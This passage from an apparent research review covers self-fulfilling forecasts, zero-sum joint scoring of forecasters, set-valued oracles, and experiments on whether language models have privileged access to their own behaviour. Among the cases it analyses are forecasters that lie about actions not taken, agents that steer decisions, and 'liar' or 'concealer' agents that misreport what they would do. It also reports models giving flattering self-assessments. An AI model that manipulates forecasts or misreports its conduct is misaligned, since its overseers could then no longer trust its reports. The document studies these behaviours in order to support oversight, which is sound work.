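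But the procedure doesn't favor good fixed points over bad ones. In the bank example, full replacement from a forecast of 0.5 leads to 0.1, while starting from 0.7 leads to 0.9. Both forecasts are honest, but one causes a bank run nine times as often as the other. The initial settings determine which one results. Treutlein and Hudson see this as safer than letting the agent choose for its own ends, though they think the safest forecasts would concern only things the agent can't influence.

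An honest forecast may also be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy tests, however the forecasts affect the outcome. The forecasts may have to be partly random. Suppose an event happens if and only if its forecast is 0.5 or less, so no single forecast is honest. A forecaster that chooses 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability is right on average, because the event happens half the time, but a test of only the 0.49 forecasts would expose the error.

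Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass every such test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. For example, if each event happened with whatever probability was forecast for it, always forecasting 0.5 would be perfectly accurate on average but would never help anyone tell which events would happen.

A stop-gradient can also fail because of other parts of the training process. Some reinforcement learning methods try different forecasts and reinforce those with the best scores, which again gives the agent credit for its influence. The same happens if a developer runs many versions of a training procedure and keeps the one whose forecasts scored best.

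### Making two forecasters compete

People often use forecasts to choose what to do. If that choice is the only way a forecast affects the outcome, they can ask for a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each action they might take. Boeken and colleagues show that this restores a single honest answer, because once the action is fixed, the event's probability does not depend on the forecast.

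*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates both the method and its main weakness with a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the care and a 20% risk with it. No forecast is honest for these patients, because any forecast above 70% brings the risk down to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. The highest-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the care they need.

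With conditional forecasts, the honest forecast is a 90% risk without care and 20% with it. The hospital would then give the care, and the forecaster's expected squared error would be 0.16. But if the forecaster falsely claims that the risk with care is above 90%, the hospital withholds the care. Only the forecast without care can then be checked, and its expected squared error is 0.09. The forecaster therefore gains by lying about the action the hospital doesn't take. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with a single forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the decision maker takes the action it would prefer if it knew the truth.

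Hudson avoids this result by using at least two forecasters and paying each one for its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the payments add up to zero. The decision maker judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gave for it, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters in the hospital claim that the risk with care is 95%. The hospital withholds care, and because both are equally accurate, each gets zero. But if one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives the care and the honest forecaster beats the other by (0.95 − 0.2)² = 0.5625, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

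Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the decision maker takes its preferred action and all the forecasters are honest about that action. They can't gain by lying about the other actions, but small lies may not reduce their payment either. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum payment works, so a developer has to introduce it deliberately.

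Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker used the models' forecasts to choose actions. Training let the models improve their scores by influencing the choice. Without competition, a model became very accurate about the actions it steered the decision maker towards, but its accuracy across all the actions soon fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. When models competed under zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision maker's results kept rising.

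In a second test, Hudson began with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum scoring between two slightly different forecasts reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. The simulation is very simplified, and both forecasts came from the same model, so the result is weak evidence about separate AI systems that know different things.

### Why the forecasters need the same information

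Hudson's theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities for every action. It doesn't cover cases where their information differs, and an original example shows how honesty can fail in such a case. A company wants to choose the plan more likely to succeed. Plan X has a 70% chance and plan Y a 65% chance. Forecaster A knows both figures, while forecaster B believes they are 60% and 30%.

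If A is honest, the company chooses X, and A beats B by (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. If A instead reports X's chance as only 60%, the company sees 60% for X and 65% for Y. It then chooses Y, the worse plan, and A beats B by (0.65 − 0.3)² = 0.1225. A gains from understating X's chance because this leads the company to choose the plan B knows less about.

Joint scoring assumes shared information to support honesty, but shared information is a defect in the unpredictability test because the two methods compare the report with different things. Joint scoring compares forecasts with an observed outcome. It uses the rival's score as a benchmark to remove any reward for choosing an easily predicted action, which works reliably only if the rival knows as much about each action as the forecaster does. When both forecasters are honest, each scores zero, but a false forecast for the chosen action scores below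 zero because the outcome counts against it.

The unpredictability test has no outcome to compare with the report. Its only evidence that the reporter used private knowledge is that an outside predictor failed to guess the answer, and that evidence disappears if the predictor has the same knowledge.

### Reporting a set of answers

When several forecasts would each come true if reported, an agent that picks one is choosing which future to bring about. Heitzig (2026) proposes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that the agent instead report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule that leaves it no choice.

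In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and the answer affects how hard people work and how much investors contribute. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would all come true. A set C is acceptable if it satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where f(C′) is the probability of success if people act on the smaller set C′. In words, whichever part of the answer people adopt, the resulting probability is in the set, and the set contains nothing else. The smaller sets include the empty one, which stands for giving no answer, so the probability without a forecast is always included.

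Several sets may meet this condition, and the agent reports the smallest, which is contained in all the others. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that it exists, because enlarging C can only add members to the right-hand side. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, theirs doesn't require f to be continuous.

Heitzig also gives a simpler version that reports an interval. It assumes that a higher single forecast never makes the event less likely, that the event's probability varies continuously with a single forecast, and that announcing a range never causes a reaction outside the range of reactions to the individual forecasts in it. The interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point reached by starting there and repeatedly asking what the probability would be if the last answer were announced. If the agent in the approval example would ask for approval with probability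 0.4 without a forecast (an invented figure), the successive answers would be 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, approaching 0.6, and the reported interval would be 0.4 to 0.6.

This removes the agent's choice, but the answer can be awkward to use. In a version of the startup example where wide ranges unsettle the founder, the smallest set runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the startup's chance without a forecast is 0.4, and asking repeatedly from there leads down to 0.1. Heitzig offers a variant that must include every single-number forecast that would come true. The result is 0.10 to 0.90, which treats the possible futures evenly but gives the founder very little information.

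Heitzig suggests the rule as a tie-break for Scientist AI, in the part of the design that decides which answers to release. The system would first have to estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives. People react only to the answer it announces, so nobody can check the other estimates directly.

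## Do AI systems know things about themselves that an outside predictor cannot work out?

When a question is about an agent's own conduct rather than a hidden object such as a diamond, an honest answer can surprise a good outside predictor only if the agent has information about itself that the predictor lacks. Philosophers call this privileged access. For example, a hungry person feels their hunger, while everyone else has to infer it from what the person says and does.

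Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues adapt the idea to language models in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026). By their strict definition, a model has privileged access to a quantity if it can reliably recover that quantity because its internal state encodes it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output text can't. An outside predictor is roughly this kind of observer.

### The standard test

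Researchers usually test for privileged access by comparing two predictions of one model's behaviour. They record how the model behaves, then train both it and a second model on that record to predict the first model's behaviour. In new situations, the second model can rely only on patterns in the record and what it has learned about models in general. If the first model predicts better, and not just because it is more capable, it is probably using internal information that the second model lacks.

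The outside predictor guesses what the agent will *say* about itself, while the second model in this test predicts what the agent will *do*. If an agent always answers "I would never lie", its reports are easy to guess, even if nobody can predict when it lies. Reports chosen by coin flip are impossible to guess, even if the agent always behaves the same way. When the agent knows what it would do and says so, guessing its report is exactly as hard as predicting its behaviour, so an accurate self-report earns a bonus only where outsiders can't predict the behaviour.

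Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, ran the test on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They gave each model a prompt and asked about a property of the reply it would give, such as its second character, whether a number would be even or odd, or whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking option. If they had asked for the reply itself, the model could have succeeded by ignoring the question and answering the prompt. The models could not write out any reasoning before answering. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others.

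Before training, the models predicted themselves about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. After training, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, managed 31.8%. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

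Two further experiments supported the same interpretation. If a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, a well-calibrated prediction of the second letter gives "a" a probability of 70%. On a task like this, training Llama on its own answers cut the average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training GPT-4o on Llama's answers cut it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so neither model could have learned the other probabilities directly from them.

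In the other experiment, Binder and colleagues changed the behaviour of the self-trained GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

The ability was limited, though. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points. The models could not predict properties that depend on a long reply, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and the training did not consistently improve their results on tests of self-knowledge that were less like the training tasks.

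### Is it enough for a model to simulate itself?

Binder and colleagues suspect the models succeed by simulating themselves. Given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount", a model's earlier layers might compute that it would continue with "Fuji", and its later layers might pick out the second letter, "u". But anyone who can run the model could give it the same sentence and read the second letter of its reply.

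*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that takes account of such shortcuts. Under it, a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the system's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with equal or less computation. Song and colleagues are responding to Comşa and Shanahan's looser definition, which counts an accurate report as introspection if the internal state helped to cause it. They object with an example in which someone takes a sleeping patient's temperature, and the patient wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone in the room could have read the same thermometer.

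Their experiment used temperature in a different sense, as the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Comşa and Shanahan had described a model that wrote a sentence about elephants and then correctly judged whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues repeated this with two GPT and two Gemini models, at temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. They asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Whatever the real setting, every model nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

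They then compared three ways of judging the temperature, using sentences written at settings of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5. In one, the model that wrote the sentence judged its own setting straight away. In the other two, either the same model or a different one read the prompt and the sentence afterwards. None of the methods beat random guessing, and models judged themselves no better than they judged each other.

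Self-simulation seems to fail this standard too, because a third party can run the model on the prompt with about the same amount of computation. Song and colleagues still cite *Looking Inward* as evidence of privileged access. For the unpredictability bonus, the answer depends on whether the developer lets the outside predictor run the agent on the situation in question. If so, the agent's output shows what it would do, and an honest self-report earns no bonus. If the predictor has only past records, the agent keeps its advantage.

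A self-report would be most useful for situations that a developer can't easily recreate, such as a task that takes days and involves other people. Those situations also require long simulations, and the models that Binder and colleagues tested already struggled with simulations the length of a short story.

### Injected concepts

Other experiments add something to a model's internal state that a reader of the text could not know about. Lindsey (2026) calls this technique concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations when it was asked to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything.

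With the injection at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and correctly named it in about 20% of trials. It reported the thought before mentioning the word, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own reply. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the ordinary Claude models in the study claimed to notice one. The injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general push towards agreement.

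Most trials failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. Lindsey also warns that the model may invent the details it adds, such as how the thought feels.

A predictor that sees only the prompt can't know whether an injection took place, so a correct report contains a little private information. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and the model notices a fifth of the injections and never reports one that didn't happen. By an original calculation, its yes-or-no reports have an entropy of 0.469 bits, but only 0.108 bits are information about whether an injection occurred. The other 0.361 bits arise because the model notices injections unreliably, and the bonus would reward these bits at the same rate as the informative ones.

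Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such reports are about the model's internal state. They added trials in which they told the model in a prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had detected real injections above chance, but they often labelled these prompts as injections too. When the researchers let the models choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and no intervention, neither could reliably tell the manipulated prompt from the injection. The models may therefore be detecting only that something is unusual.

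The review gives a similarly modest account of other positive results:

- *Looking Inward* shows privileged access, but only after fine-tuning, and the models may simply be simulating their own replies.
- Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to different features in a decision, and the models reported those weights accurately. They may have stored this knowledge during training instead of observing the decision as they made it.
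- Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences by the activations they caused in a model, and the model learned to predict the categories from examples. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could do as well using only the words of the sentences.

Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models could control these activations. Aoki and colleagues tested this by having four models repeat one sentence for 50 turns while receiving a score calculated from their activations. The text couldn't change, so a model could raise its score only by changing its internal state. The effects were small and differed between models and datasets.

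Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense, which would require the model to represent its own states *as* states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed some size could be perfectly reliable without doing this. The unpredictability bonus doesn't require this stronger condition, because a developer would still learn something from the rule's report that the text doesn't reveal.

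### Do a model's explanations contain anything extra?

People more often ask a model why it did something than what the second letter of its answer would be. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether the explanations it gives are useful for predicting what it will do next. A model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Another model then predicted how it would answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

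(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 86% would score 0.06/0.20 = 30%. The average scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions.

To look for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families:

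| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

Some of the difference may come from models using reasoning they had written before answering. The Gemma models don't write out such reasoning, and their advantage was the smallest, though still statistically significant. In every family, another model's explanation gave at least 88% of the benefit. The comparison was also easier for the models than the standard test, because the other model had not trained on any record of the first model's behaviour.

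Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictor models. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

### Evidence for the outsider

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the standard test to odd behaviour that arises in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When an automated investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Thousands of experiments like this produced questions with known answers, of the form "Would this edit have changed your behaviour?"

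They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on such questions, each on its own behaviour and on the other's. The models trained on each other did as well as those trained on themselves, so they found no evidence of privileged access. They note that Li and colleagues did find it in a narrower setting, where researchers plant a hint in the prompt and ask whether removing it would change the answer. Both models in the new test are small, and the weakest model in *Looking Inward* had almost no advantage either, so the result may not hold for larger models. However, the researchers also trained the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on its own behaviour, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the transcript and the question.

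The broadest negative result comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026). The study tested models from six laboratories on nine evaluations, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. For each evaluation, it measured how often a model showed the behaviour under different conditions and correlated those rates with predictions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the behaviour, and 0 would mean that they were no help.

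| Information given | Who made the prediction, and about what | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Model's record under other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| Model's record under other conditions | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |
| Exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test questions | The model, about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
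| Exact test questions | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |

The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which may have been better at forecasting than some of the models it was compared with. But the models were no better at predicting themselves from their own record than at predicting another model from that model's record. The 0.35 in the last row also benefits from averaging, because an average of many answers is usually steadier than a single one. The fairest comparison is between asking a model about itself and asking the same model, with the same information, about AI agents in general. Asking about itself gave no improvement.

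On some evaluations, nearly all the reliably measurable variation was specific to the individual model, so there was something for the models to know about themselves. Their answers about themselves added a little information beyond the average behaviour of other models (a correlation of 0.12 after allowing for that average), but some of this could come from reading the test questions more carefully. Newer and larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general.

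Blandfort and Pawar suggest why their results differ from those in *Looking Inward*. A model forms its reply to one prompt as it processes that prompt, so training can teach it to predict the reply from that computation. No single computation represents how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, the models improved only at the kind of prediction they had practised. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so they had to predict behaviour that was changing as they learned.

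On this account, a model might have privileged access to what it's about to say but not to its general tendencies. These tendencies matter more for safety, because developers mostly want to know how an agent will act in situations they haven't tested.

### What the bonus would reward

Suppose an agent sometimes has the chance to take a risky shortcut. The outside predictor has studied the agent's record and gives a 70% chance that it will ask for approval first. Nobody can run the situation in advance, so the developer asks the agent what it would do. This table shows an original calculation.

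| Agent | What it reports | Bonus (bits) | True reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, without privileged access | Always "I would ask" | 0 | 70% |
| Random, without privileged access | "I would ask" 70% of the time | 0.881 | 58% |
| Honest, with privileged access | What it would do | 0.881 | 100% |
| Liar, with privileged access | The opposite of what it would do | 0.881 | 0% |
| Concealer, with privileged access | Always "I would ask" | 0 | 70% |

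Without privileged access, the honest agent can do no better than the outsider's best guess, so its report is fully predictable. The vault's honest reporter was in the same position when the outside predictor could read the private state. If graders approve each answer with the probability they give it, 0.7 or 0.3, and λ is 0.364 as before, then under the exponential formula the agent says "I would not ask" a quarter of the time, at random. Its reports are then true only 60% of the time, so the bonus makes an honest but ignorant agent less accurate. The accept-or-reject version would keep only the random confessions, 70% of which are false.

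An honest agent with privileged access earns the bonus and is always right, but the liar scores just as well, as in the vault example. A developer could tell them apart only by comparing each agent's report with what it actually does, and a developer who can do that can grade the report directly, without the bonus. Predicting its own behavior better than the outside predictor does shows that an agent has the knowledge, but not that it will report what it knows when the answer is unwelcome.

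The honest agent without privileged access gives exactly the same answers as the concealer. This is a practical problem, because models often give reassuring answers whatever the facts. When tested on giving in to pressure, Llama-3.3-70B said it would never abandon a correct answer, but the measured rate at which it did so varied by subject. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting. For situations nobody can measure, they recommend asking about capable AI agents in general, which predicts a model's behaviour as well as asking about that model does, and with less bias.

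Training a model to predict itself doesn't settle the question either. The argument of Friedl and colleagues still applies, because such training covers only situations that developers can run. Lindsey also suggests that a model with better access to its own states might be better at deception.
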